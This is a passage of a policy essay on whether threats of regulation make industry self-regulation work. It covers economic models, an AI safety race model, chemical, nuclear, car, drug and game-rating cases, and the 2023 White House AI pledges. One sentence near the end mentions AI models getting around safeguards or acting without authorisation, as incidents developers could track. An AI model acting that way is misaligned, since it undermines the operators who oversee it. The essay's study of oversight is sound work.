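Suppose a campaign costs the group a tenth of what the full legal standard would be worth to it, and meeting the full standard would cost the industry 100. If a campaign has a 50% chance of producing the law, the group will campaign unless the industry already meets at least 80% of the standard. At 80%, the group's expected gain from campaigning is half of the missing 20%, which only equals the campaign's cost. In the model, costs rise with the square of the effort, so meeting 80% of the standard costs the industry 64. Doing nothing costs it 100 half the time, or 50 on average, so the industry does nothing and risks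 the law. The table applies the same formula to other probabilities.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Share of the standard that keeps the group out | Cost of meeting that share | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None, a campaign isn't worth it | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Acts, a little |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Nothing, and gambles |
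| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Acts, a lot |

With these numbers, the industry restrains itself when the chance is between 10% and about 17%, and again when it is above about 75%, but not in between. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures, an early burst of voluntary action may be followed by a quiet period and then a second burst. As the campaign's cost to the group rises, the gap shrinks and eventually disappears.

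Uncertainty about the group's campaign costs can also raise or lower voluntary effort. In one set of simulations, Lyon and Maxwell made the cost of a campaign harder to predict without changing its average. The industry's voluntary effort rose from 64% of the legal standard to 74%, because it was now worth guarding against a group that could campaign cheaply. In another set, where campaigns were cheap on average, effort fell from 90% to 78%, because deterring a group with the lowest costs had become too expensive and the industry did only enough to deter one with the highest. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that such uncertainty may be why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in 2004, when the Bush administration firmly opposed mandatory limits.

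Lyon and Maxwell's model makes the weak form of the claim, that a threat helps, harder to test than it first appears. If pledges weaken while a law is becoming more likely, the threat may have no effect, or the law may have become likely enough that companies find it cheaper to gamble than to restrain themselves. The model is weak evidence against the view that threats don't matter at all, because it assumes that companies have no other motive for restraint.

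### When the threat fades

Suppose that political support for regulation falls, and the chance of the law drops to 10% if nobody acts and 5% if everybody does. Acting then saves the developer 5 but still costs 30. The developer will keep its safeguards only if they are worth more than 25 to it in other ways, for example because customers demand them or they prevent expensive accidents.

This assumes that the 30 is a running cost. If the developer has already spent the money and can't get it back, it saves nothing by abandoning the safeguards, so it keeps them. The formal models mostly assume this second case. Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary cuts as binding, and give the example of a firm that builds them into its production technology or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Lyon and Maxwell treat them as an irreversible investment. These models therefore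 address why restraint emerges, and we can't learn much from them about whether it lasts.

A company can quickly rewrite a published policy, but it has little reason to discard tests it has already built or server security it has already put in place. Testing each new AI model costs money, and holding back one that fails costs more as competitors get closer. If the models of self-regulation are right about companies' motives, a fading threat of regulation should weaken promises to delay or stop before it weakens promises to publish documents.

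### Keeping the promise

Once the developer has signed the pledge, its calculation changes, because its signature has already helped lower the chance of the law to 10%. It could quietly skip the safeguards and save 30, but if somebody finds out and the chance returns to 50%, it loses 40. The threat of the law alone is therefore reason enough to keep the promise only if the chance of detection is above 75%.

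Those odds are high for something that happens inside a company. If they were 25%, the prospect of the bill's return would be worth only 10, and an agency would need the power to fine the developer more than 80 to make up the difference. After politics has turned, the bill's return would cost the developer at most 5, and the fine would have to exceed 115.

A legislative threat mostly explains why companies make pledges. Whether they keep them depends more on whether somebody checks and what that person can do about a breach. This is closer to an executive threat, since a prosecutor who treats a broken public promise as deceiving customers or investors, for instance, doesn't need a new law. The two threats can also work against each other. If a company can be punished for breaking a specific pledge but not for declining to make one, it has a reason to keep its pledges vague or not make any.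 Enforcement would then improve compliance but reduce the number of useful pledges.

Glachant (2004) modelled agreements that polluters sign under the threat of a stricter quota. The agreements are not legally binding, as is usual in practice, and the polluter can lobby the legislature. In the model, these agreements never reach the best level of pollution control for society, but they sometimes do better than the quota would have.

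A further problem is that a pledge that averts a law removes the main reason for keeping the pledge, unless legislators are prepared to start again. This problem is familiar from the European PVC and paper schemes that Héritier and Eckert (2007) studied in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*.

### Why legislators may be unable to threaten

Economists mostly take the chance of a law as given in their models. Political scientists who built on Fritz Scharpf's idea of the shadow of hierarchy have spent more time studying where that chance comes from.

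Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe the relationship between a public authority and an industry that regulates itself as an informal contract between a principal and an agent. The principal can monitor the agent constantly or wait for others to report problems, and can threaten new legislation if things go badly. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect the principal to lose control when the subject is technically complex and when several principals want different things. Both conditions seem to apply to AI, where the companies know most about the technology and a legislature has several committees, chambers and parties.

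Legislators leave rule-making to industry partly because they lack expertise. A legislature that couldn't write good rules for PVC recycling or AI training can still threaten to write bad ones, which might frighten companies more. But bad rules would hurt legislators too, and companies know this, so the threat is often not very convincing.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl give an example from Stijn Smismans's study of European labour relations. Employers' associations and trade unions negotiate agreements at the European level, and the Commission and the Council can refuse to endorse them. In practice this power has mattered little, because refusing to implement an agreement would damage the credibility of the whole arrangement. Smismans concluded that this looked more like ineffective self-governance in the absence of government than self-governance that complements it.

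Governments also delegate to make policy more stable, because an arrangement outside the legislature is less exposed to changes of government. That advantage disappears if companies restrain themselves only out of fear of a law, since the next election can remove the fear.

*Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* is more optimistic. It argues that in some situations a government's best policy is to regulate with some probability, rather than with certainty, and that this threat is credible because the government has no reason to go back on it later. This answers the objection that legislators are bluffing, at least in those situations, but the argument assumes a single government with stable aims.

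Companies can also spend money on making the law less likely. In the worked example, if 20 spent on lobbying lowered the chance of the law from 50% to 10%, the developer would prefer that to safeguards costing 30. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the threat of legislation as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In this model, a voluntary agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota. Glachant reached a less favourable conclusion a year later, when he dropped the assumption that polluters keep their word.

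Pledges may even be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these programmes as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may also use them when opponents have already made a tougher policy, such as an environmental tax, politically impossible. The number of pledges would then rise just as the chance of a binding policy vanished.

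### A race in which developers can make promises

None of these models includes the competition that AI developers often give as their reason for not slowing down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models that competition but does not include a legislature.

Two developers race towards a large prize. At each step they can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. In the main settings, the prize is 10,000, the race takes about 100 steps at the careful pace, and a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. The prize is therefore worth about 100 per step to a careful winner and 150 to a fast one. Ignoring the small costs and profits along the way, each developer's average gain per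 step depends on the risk of disaster as follows.

| Risk of disaster | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both cut corners | A developer that cuts corners against a careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

The careful developer in the last column gets almost nothing because it loses the race. At a risk of 50%, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. The two herders sharing a meadow were in the same position. With these settings, the dilemma occurs at risks from about 33% to 78%. At higher risks, developers tend to end up careful without any help. At lower risks, they earn more as a group by cutting corners, which Han and colleagues call the socially preferred outcome.

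They then let developers promise each other to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that declines can cut corners without penalty. Five strategies compete:

- promise, keep the promise, but leave punishing to others
- promise, keep the promise and punish a partner who breaks theirs
- promise and cheat
- make no promise and cut corners openly
- make no promise and be careful anyway

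Punishing a cheater slows down both the cheater and the developer that punishes it. Han and colleagues model 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new, and calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

When the risk of disaster is low, developers who openly cut corners dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma range, developers who promise to be careful and punish cheaters take over, and at higher risks most are careful without promising. This depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. A cheater moves at a speed of 1.5, and punishment slows it to 0.5. If punishing slows a careful developer from 1 to 0.7, it still wins the race. If punishing slows it from 1 to 0, cheaters begin to appear.

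Han and colleagues also tried having an outside institution punish the cheaters, and suggest the European Union or the United Nations as examples. The results were similar, though weaker in the dilemma range if the institution could slow cheaters by only 0.5. Punishing everybody who cut corners, whether or not they had promised anything, discouraged risk-taking even where the risk was low, which is what they mean by over-regulation.

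I would not read much into the part about over-regulation.

The model's measure of what is socially preferred counts only the developers' gains, and the only loss it counts from a disaster is the winner's profits. It leaves out harm to anyone else, so the range in which cutting corners looks good for society is probably much too wide. The method also assumes that developers learn by copying those who did well in many earlier races, but a handful of companies in a single race, where a disaster might happen only once, would have little to copy.

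### Does the punisher have to be a state?

In this model, companies don't need the threat of a law to restrain themselves. Other developers can enforce safety if they can punish a cheater without hurting themselves too much, much as the farmers of Valencia fined one another in their own water court. Developers don't need a legal threat to sign up either. Those who promise to be careful are careful only towards others who have promised, and cut corners against everybody else, so staying out brings no advantage. Cutting corners would be an alarming way to enforce safety in practice, but Han and colleagues report that overall safety is similar in a version where these developers are always careful.

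The model doesn't specify how one company would slow down another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheater's public reputation, which works only if customers or investors care. They also say that legal contracts could make the promises binding, but a contract usually needs a court. This would involve the state, but to enforce promises the companies had made to each other, not to threaten them with new rules. The state played the same role in Raymond Basin, where the judge adopted the pumpers' agreement as his judgment.

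The institution in the model is similarly limited. It punishes developers who break a promise and leaves alone those who never made one, so it needs the power to enforce pledges but not to set standards. A government agency could do this, but so could any body that developers had given the means to penalise them.

Punishing a breach requires knowing about it, and the model makes this easier than it is by letting a developer respond whenever its partner cuts corners. Villagers who patrolled their forest on horseback could see who was cutting poles, but a developer can't easily see whether a competitor ran the tests it promised to run, or what it did with the results. Competitors might learn this from an auditor they all pay for or an employee who talks. A state with inspection powers could also find out, which would help even if it never threatened to pass a law.

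## What happened in other industries when the threat of a law rose and fell?

Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to tell the government how much of each one they release, so outsiders can check whether companies that promised to pollute less did so. Corporate promises can rarely be checked this way, which is why researchers know so much about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme.

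### A promise that nobody checked

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people, and the leak damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, made the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership.

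It is unclear how much of this was due to fear of regulation. Jennifer Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. That description covers public distrust as well as the threat of a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that Givel, who used previously confidential industry documents, thought the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it had little success at first, because Congress passed a far stricter Clean Air Act in 1990.

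*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the programme demanded. Its more than one hundred management practices told companies what to do but not how much to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish one another.

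King and Lenox used 1987–1996 emissions reports from 3,606 plants to compare each plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, with an estimate based on its size and branch of the industry. Companies in Responsible Care tended to be large and well known. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies, as one would expect if some had joined to shield themselves from scrutiny.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with other companies, but not when they compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left, so the second comparison was based on little data. In another calculation, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the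 programme may have helped non-members more by drawing attention to them. They also warn that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. Those that struggle most to clean up may be the keenest to join, to learn from others or to look better. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local politics forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but this does not by itself change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

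They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of the usual decline. The estimate may not be very reliable, because an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no clear difference, with plausible effects ranging from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. But neither version found that the programme had reduced pollution by a useful amount. Researchers disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe both sides as arguing "with equal conviction".

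Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents, which the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied in a later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They put the cost of accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company pays much of that itself in wrecked equipment and lost production, whereas its neighbours bear most of the cost of its pollution. The programme could therefore help by telling companies how to prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do.

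None of these studies measures the effect of a legislative threat, because they compare members with non-members, and both groups faced the same Congress and the same Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They do show that a pledge without outside checks or penalties can fail even when companies badly want to improve their industry's image. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failing to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. That gives careful companies a reason to organise and careless ones a reason to join without changing anything.

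The association later accepted part of this criticism. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system.

### Inspections helped, threats did not

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has let companies escape most of the penalty for violations they find themselves, report promptly and fix. Companies that use the policy are in effect promising to police themselves, and the agency can't easily tell whether they mean it.

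In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance, using a sample of American plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Plants that made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to follow through, while those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to.

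Inspections also threaten plants, but one explanation for why they help and explicit threats don't is that inspections work after the promise, by making it more likely that somebody will notice if a plant does nothing. An explicit threat works before the promise, by pushing reluctant plants to sign, and those plants may never have intended to do more. Short and Toffel put more weight on motivation, and argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Their data can't fully separate the two explanations, because threats were not assigned to plants at random.

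In either case, the finding concerns executive power under a law that already existed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their work also bears on the claim that threats explain why companies make pledges. Their earlier paper on the same policy, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that plants were more likely to report their own violations soon after an enforcement action. So pressure from a regulator led more plants to come forward, but explicit threats attracted plants that were less likely to change.

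### Nuclear power's gorilla in the closet

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects the plants. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, spend days watching operators work. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private meeting. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

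In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, Joseph Rees judged the organization highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when each knew that one more accident anywhere could close every nuclear plant in the country. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but a spill at one company's plant did not threaten to close another's.

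King and Lenox compare the two programmes and emphasise that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition among them. The industry also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could punish a utility that ignored its peers. INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then send its own inspectors, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown.

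Peer pressure alone achieved little at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised the management for years. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's complaints to the utility's board helped to force out its top managers only after the closure.

INPO is probably the best case for a shadow of hierarchy, because the state had the power to act and the industry knew it, yet the industry did most of the daily work itself. But it is a single case without a comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. The commission's power to close a plant was permanent, so the case doesn't show what would have happened to INPO if the threat had gone away.

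In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. They draw four lessons from each industry, based on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They have two AI groups in mind: the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, and a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. They think such groups can use the developers' expertise without overburdening them. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups and two are for national regulators, so they don't expect the industry to manage alone.

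Aviation and nuclear power make this a favourable comparison because both have powerful regulators, which can ground an aircraft or close a reactor, and customers who are frightened by accidents. Aviation's best-known voluntary scheme depends on the regulator holding back. Since 1976 pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Pilots would have little reason to use the scheme if there were no penalty to escape, or if the regulator could read their reports.

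### Europe's carmakers and a threat that took ten years

The European Commission paid little attention to the PVC and paper recycling schemes once they existed, and when Héritier and Eckert compared them in 2007, PVC was well behind paper. The PVC industry then improved, although no PVC law had passed. It had originally promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010, beyond what the law already required. By its own count it reached about 260,000 tonnes, largely because it had started to subsidise recyclers, and it then launched a successor programme. This is some evidence against the view that a pledge weakens once the threat of a law fades, but the industry did its own counting and still had reason to fear that the EU would return to the subject.

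The Commission kept up its interest much better with cars. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise a year later, with a 2009 deadline. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry failed, and the EU set up a system to publish the average every year.

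The carmakers missed the target. In 2006 the average was still about 161 grams, and in February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. By 2008 the average had fallen to about 154, roughly two-thirds of the way to the target. In April 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target based on the weight of its cars, with fines that rose to €95 per car for each gram over.

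Official emissions fell by a little over 2 grams a year from 1995 to 2006 and by more than 5 grams a year from 2007 to 2013, when the average reached about 127 grams, two years before the deadline. Fuel prices, the recession of 2008 and new national taxes on high-emission cars all contributed to the faster fall. The law's fines also gave carmakers a strong reason to lower their test results, and much of the improvement happened only in the laboratory. Cars used about 10% more fuel on the road than in the test in 2001 and about 40% more by 2015.

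The pledge failed partly because it bound the association and not the companies. No single manufacturer had promised anything specific, so one that sold heavier and more powerful cars gained the sales while the whole industry shared the blame. The threat of a law was also too distant. Buyers wanted larger cars immediately, but a law could not realistically bind anyone until after the 2008 deadline. Binding rules took effect in 2012, fourteen years after the pledge, and it is hard to see what the carmakers lost by missing their target.

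### Drug prices before and after the Clinton health plan

American drug makers raised their prices quickly in the 1980s, and by 1992 politicians of both parties were attacking the companies for it. Bill Clinton won the presidency that year after promising health reform. His plan, which reached Congress in autumn 1993, would have given the government ways to hold down drug prices. The plan had failed by September 1994. This is a rare case of a serious threat of regulation that rose and disappeared within about three years.

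All drug makers faced the same public anger, but some had more to lose from price controls, such as those whose patents had many years left to run. *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, an early version of Sara Fisher Ellison and Catherine Wolfram's study, found that companies with longer patent lives slowed their price increases more than competitors in 1992 and 1994. So did companies that had recently increased the contributions of their political action committees, the funds through which American companies support candidates. In 1993 the companies' price increases were hard to tell apart, perhaps because most companies had pledged to keep them below inflation.

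The published version, *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006), puts more emphasis on coordination. More vulnerable firms were more likely to take steps to head off regulation, most notably settling on the same percentage price increase in 1993. Ellison and Wolfram see this as the obvious solution to a collective action problem. A common percentage also made it easy to see which firms were cheating.

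A joint promise to limit price increases also looks like price fixing, even if it keeps prices down. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department to approve one in 1993, and the department refused, so companies had to make their pledges separately.

This is better evidence that a legislative threat causes restraint than most of the other cases provide. When a whole industry makes a pledge after a scandal, public anger could explain it just as well as the prospect of a law. Anger does not explain why companies with long patents held back more than companies with short ones, but fear of price controls does. Patent life also affects how companies price their drugs in normal times, so there could be other explanations, but the timing makes fear of regulation more plausible.

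Restraint on drug prices lasted for several years after the threat had gone, and then faded. The US consumer price index for prescription drugs rose by 9.9% in 1991, 3.9% in 1993 and 3.4% in 1994, but by only 1.9% in 1995, which was less than general inflation. It did not rise by more than 5% again until 1999. This makes the period after the collapse harder to interpret, because prices should have jumped in 1995 if the threat had been the only reason for restraint.

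One likely reason is that employers were moving their workers into managed care plans, which bargained with drug makers and could leave an expensive drug off their lists of covered drugs. These plans were doing much of what the government had threatened to do. The index is a rough guide because it includes generic drugs and misses some of the discounts the plans obtained. Still, the case gives little support to the idea that companies drop their promises as soon as a bill dies, or to the idea that they keep them out of habit.

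The threat returned in a different form in 2025. Axios' *Why drug price controls are all the rage* (2025) reports that President Trump announced a series of deals in which drug companies offered Americans better prices, while his administration kept open its threat to impose lower prices in Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Axios judged that threat to be a much larger financial risk to manufacturers than the Democrats' drug-pricing law of a few years earlier. It also quoted a suggestion that all this might be political theatre. The episode supports the claim that threats produce pledges, but it is too recent to show much about whether companies will keep them, particularly if the threat is withdrawn.

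### A rating board that outlived the bill

The US video game industry's rating system is one of the clearest examples of a legislative threat producing self-regulation. In December 1993 two senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. A few weeks later Lieberman introduced a bill for a federal commission that could step in if the industry did not produce an acceptable rating system. The big game companies formed a trade association, and by September 1994 they had set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. The bill went no further.

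The board still rates nearly every game sold in American shops. It uses what publishers submit to give each game an age category, such as M for players aged 17 and over, and it can fine publishers that hide content. Its power comes mostly from console makers, which do not allow unrated games on their machines, and large retailers, which will not stock them. A publisher that left the system would immediately lose most of its customers, even without pressure from Congress.

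Compliance by shops came much more slowly than the board itself. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent teenagers into shops and found that 85% of them could buy an M-rated game. The FTC repeated the test every few years and published the results. By 2011 the figure was 13%, lower than for cinema tickets, DVDs or music with a similar warning. The sales were legal and the FTC had no power to stop them, so it only counted them and later named the shops.

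Several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors during those years, but courts struck them down. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that California's law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ruling removed the threat of such a law more completely than any election could have. In the FTC's last published survey, two years later, teenagers' success rate in buying such games was still 13%. The board kept working, and in 2018 it added a label for games that sell extra items to players, shortly after a senator wrote to it about them.

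This is the strongest case against the claim that a pledge can't survive without the threat of a law. However, publishers gave up little by accepting M ratings, because a game with an M rating can still sell millions of copies. A pledge to cancel their most violent games would have been a better test.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the state threatened | Did companies keep the promise? | What happened later |
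|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No specific law | Not on pollution, apparently yes on accidents | Outside certification from 2005 |
| EPA audit policy | Penalties under existing law | More often where inspections were frequent | The agency kept its powers |
| Nuclear peer inspection | To close plants, under existing law | Yes, in Rees's judgement | The regulator kept its powers |
| PVC and paper recycling | EU legislation | Paper yes, PVC late | The PVC scheme outlived the threat |
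| Carmakers' CO2 pledge | EU legislation | No | The EU passed the law in 2009 |
| Drug prices | Price controls in the Clinton plan | Yes in 1993 | Restraint lasted into the late 1990s |
| Video game ratings | A federal commission | Eventually | The board outlived the threat |

Nearly all the cases fit the claim that companies make pledges when the state might act. But researchers chose these cases because there was a pledge to study, so the cases cannot show how often an industry faces a threat and does nothing. Responsible Care may also have been a response to public opinion more than to the threat of a law from Congress. The drug industry is the only case in which comparing companies helps to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of public alarm. The evidence for the weak form of the claim is therefore reasonable, but there is hardly any for the strong form.

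The threat of a new law did little by itself to make companies keep their promises, even when it lasted a decade, as it did for the carmakers. Companies complied best where a regulator, an insurer or a shop checked each one and could penalise those that failed. King later took a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, adds that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the few free riders to do the same.

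The evidence is thinnest on whether self-regulation survives once the threat of a law is gone, because the threat disappeared in only a few cases. The game ratings and the PVC scheme lasted without it, and the drug makers' restraint did for a time, but by then console makers, recycling subsidies and managed care plans, respectively, were helping to sustain them. None of the industries kept an expensive promise for many years after both the threat and the commercial reason for keeping it had gone. Such a case would be the best evidence against the view that self-regulation depends on the state.

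### How far this carries over to AI

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, compared with the several dozen utilities that founded INPO. In a smaller group, it is easier to notice which companies haven't joined and harder for one company's poor performance to be hidden by the industry average, as it could be among carmakers. But the utilities mostly served separate territories and had little to lose by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers, and information that would help a competitor become safer may also help it catch up. Competition law, which stopped drug makers from making a joint promise, could also be an obstacle for AI developers, at least if they agreed to delay products or limit sales.

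A bigger difference is speed. The EU took two years to pass its car regulation after deciding that the pledge had failed, and another three to start applying it. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. Even a credible threat of legislation is weak on that schedule, because the company can finish whatever the law was supposed to prevent before it applies. An agency can act faster with powers it already has. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant and can order a shutdown without waiting for Congress, but it has those powers because Congress passed a law decades earlier.

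Measurement is probably the greatest obstacle. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only because a law required plants to report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Like the Responsible Care codes, an AI developer's safety framework mostly describes procedures and lets the company set its own thresholds. But outsiders have no equivalent of the emissions reports to check whether a framework makes a difference. The worst harms people fear from AI are also rare or have never happened, so a developer's good record may not show that its framework works.

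Reactor operators track unplanned shutdowns and pilots report near misses because these smaller failures happen often enough to show whether safety is getting better or worse. AI developers could similarly track incidents in which a model gets around a safeguard or does something its operators did not authorise. They would need to agree on what counts as an incident and report to someone who can compare companies. The pilots' scheme suggests that this works better if the person who collects the reports does not also hand out the penalties.

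## Were the AI companies' first safety pledges made under a threat of law?

When American drug makers held back their price increases in 1993, they could read the Clinton plan and estimate what it would cost them. The seven AI companies that made safety promises at the White House in 2023 had no comparable plan to study. Congress had no bill on advanced AI close to a vote, although President Biden and his staff repeatedly said the country needed one.

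### What the White House told the companies

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the companies attack their models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and pictures, report publicly on major new models, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

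The companies said in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* that they intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House added that the promises were only a first step towards binding obligations. When eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

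When Biden announced the July commitments, he said that managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (Biden, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the government needed legislation to hold companies accountable and to make the safeguards last (Axios, *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023). Members of Congress from both parties agreed that a law was necessary, according to Nextgov's *Biden* (2023).

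Biden's threat was unusual because he told AI companies that he would seek a law whatever they did, whereas the European Commission had threatened carmakers with one only if they failed. A company that believed him could not expect to avoid a law by signing.

The companies may not have believed him. Republicans had controlled the House of Representatives since January, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported in June that the administration chose voluntary pledges partly because it worried that regulation would come too slowly. This resembles Lyon's account, in which governments turn to voluntary programmes when they can't get a tougher policy. The White House may have wanted pledges because its threat to legislate was weak.

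A company could also believe that a law was coming and sign a pledge to influence what the law required. In the earlier example, a law would cost the developer 100 and safeguards would cost it 30. If its pledge leaves the chance of a law at 50%, but legislators copy the pledge and write a law that costs only 30, the developer's expected cost from the law falls from 50 to 15. It saves 35 by spending 30. A company that already did most of what it was promising could get the same benefit for much less.

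The executive threat was more immediate. In mid-July, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to consumers, and the White House was already preparing an executive order. Biden signed the order on 30 October, using a 1950 defence production law to make developers report their largest training runs and red-teaming results to the government. He had ordered part of the pledge to become a legal duty just over three months after the companies made it, with no exemption for the signatories.

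Signing also added to the companies' legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the FTC can treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Zients promised to use "every lever" the government had, but officials had no clear plan for making a company keep its promises.

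### Brussels and Sacramento

A threat of law could have come from Washington, but also from Europe, where American companies sell, or from California, where many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters.

| Pledge | Washington | Brussels | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| First White House commitments, July 2023 | Executive order in preparation, no bill near a vote | Parliament had adopted its version of the AI Act in June | No bill on frontier models |
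| Second White House round and Anthropic's framework, September 2023 | Order still in preparation, two senators had proposed licensing | Parliament and governments were negotiating the final text | An outline bill |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Order in force, no bill near a vote | Governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day of the pledge | The state senate passed SB 1047 on the same day |

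The AI Act was the only law almost certain to pass, so companies had little to gain by trying to prevent it, but its content was still undecided. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that the developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct instead of detailed rules. Companies that had published safety policies had an interest in that debate. In December the EU settled on binding duties, with a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance.

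European leaders also wanted pledges because they recognised that companies would have to make voluntary commitments to cover the period before the EU's AI Act took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023).

### Seoul, May 2024

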